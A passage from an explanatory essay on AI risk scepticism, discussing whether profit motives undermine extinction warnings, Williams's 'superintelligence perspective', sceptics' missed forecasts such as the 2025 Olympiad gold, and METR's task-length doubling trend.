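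But a belief can be both profitable and true. In the 1980s the chemical company DuPont came to support international limits on the gases that damage the ozone layer, and it stood to gain from selling substitutes. The hole in the ozone layer was still real, and scientists with no such financial stake had measured it.

A person's motive affects how much weight their word deserves. If a company would warn of extinction just as often whether or not the danger was real, its warning is no evidence either way. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a researcher who gives up a fortune to warn people is four times as likely to do so if the danger is real. Someone who had put the danger at 10 per cent should then raise it to about 31 per cent. In both cases, a profit motive is no reason to think the danger less likely. The same goes for promises to cure every disease, which also help companies raise money.

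### Speed, scale and direction

Williams tries to separate what sceptics have shown from what they haven't. He describes a "superintelligence perspective" with three claims: AI will soon do most of the work of improving AI, this will quickly produce systems far more capable than any person, and those systems will transform the world soon after they arrive. Each claim combines a direction of change with its speed and scale.

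Williams leans towards scepticism. Changes this large and fast have never happened before, so he thinks predictions of them need very strong evidence. But he knows of no decisive argument against these predictions, and he thinks the best sceptical arguments show only that self-improvement will be slower, superintelligence more uneven and the transformation more gradual. He counts Pinker and Narayanan among the responsible sceptics, who accept how quickly AI is improving.

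The sceptics' forecasts have sometimes been poor. In 2022, forecasters with excellent records gave a 2.3 per cent chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it won one in July 2025. Williams also cites METR, which measures software tasks by how long they take skilled people. The longest tasks that AI can complete half the time have doubled in length about every seven months since 2019, and every three to four months since 2024.

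Task length has to double about eight times to go from a working day to a working year. That would take about 56 months at the older rate, but only 32 at one doubling every four months. The two extra years would give developers more chances to find faults while the damage is still small, but would also delay any cures. The trend might also slow down or stop before then.

Williams's "direction" covers what machines will be able to do and how much they will change, but not what they will try to do or whether people will use them well. A sceptic can therefore agree with him about the direction and still doubt both extinction and a world without harm.
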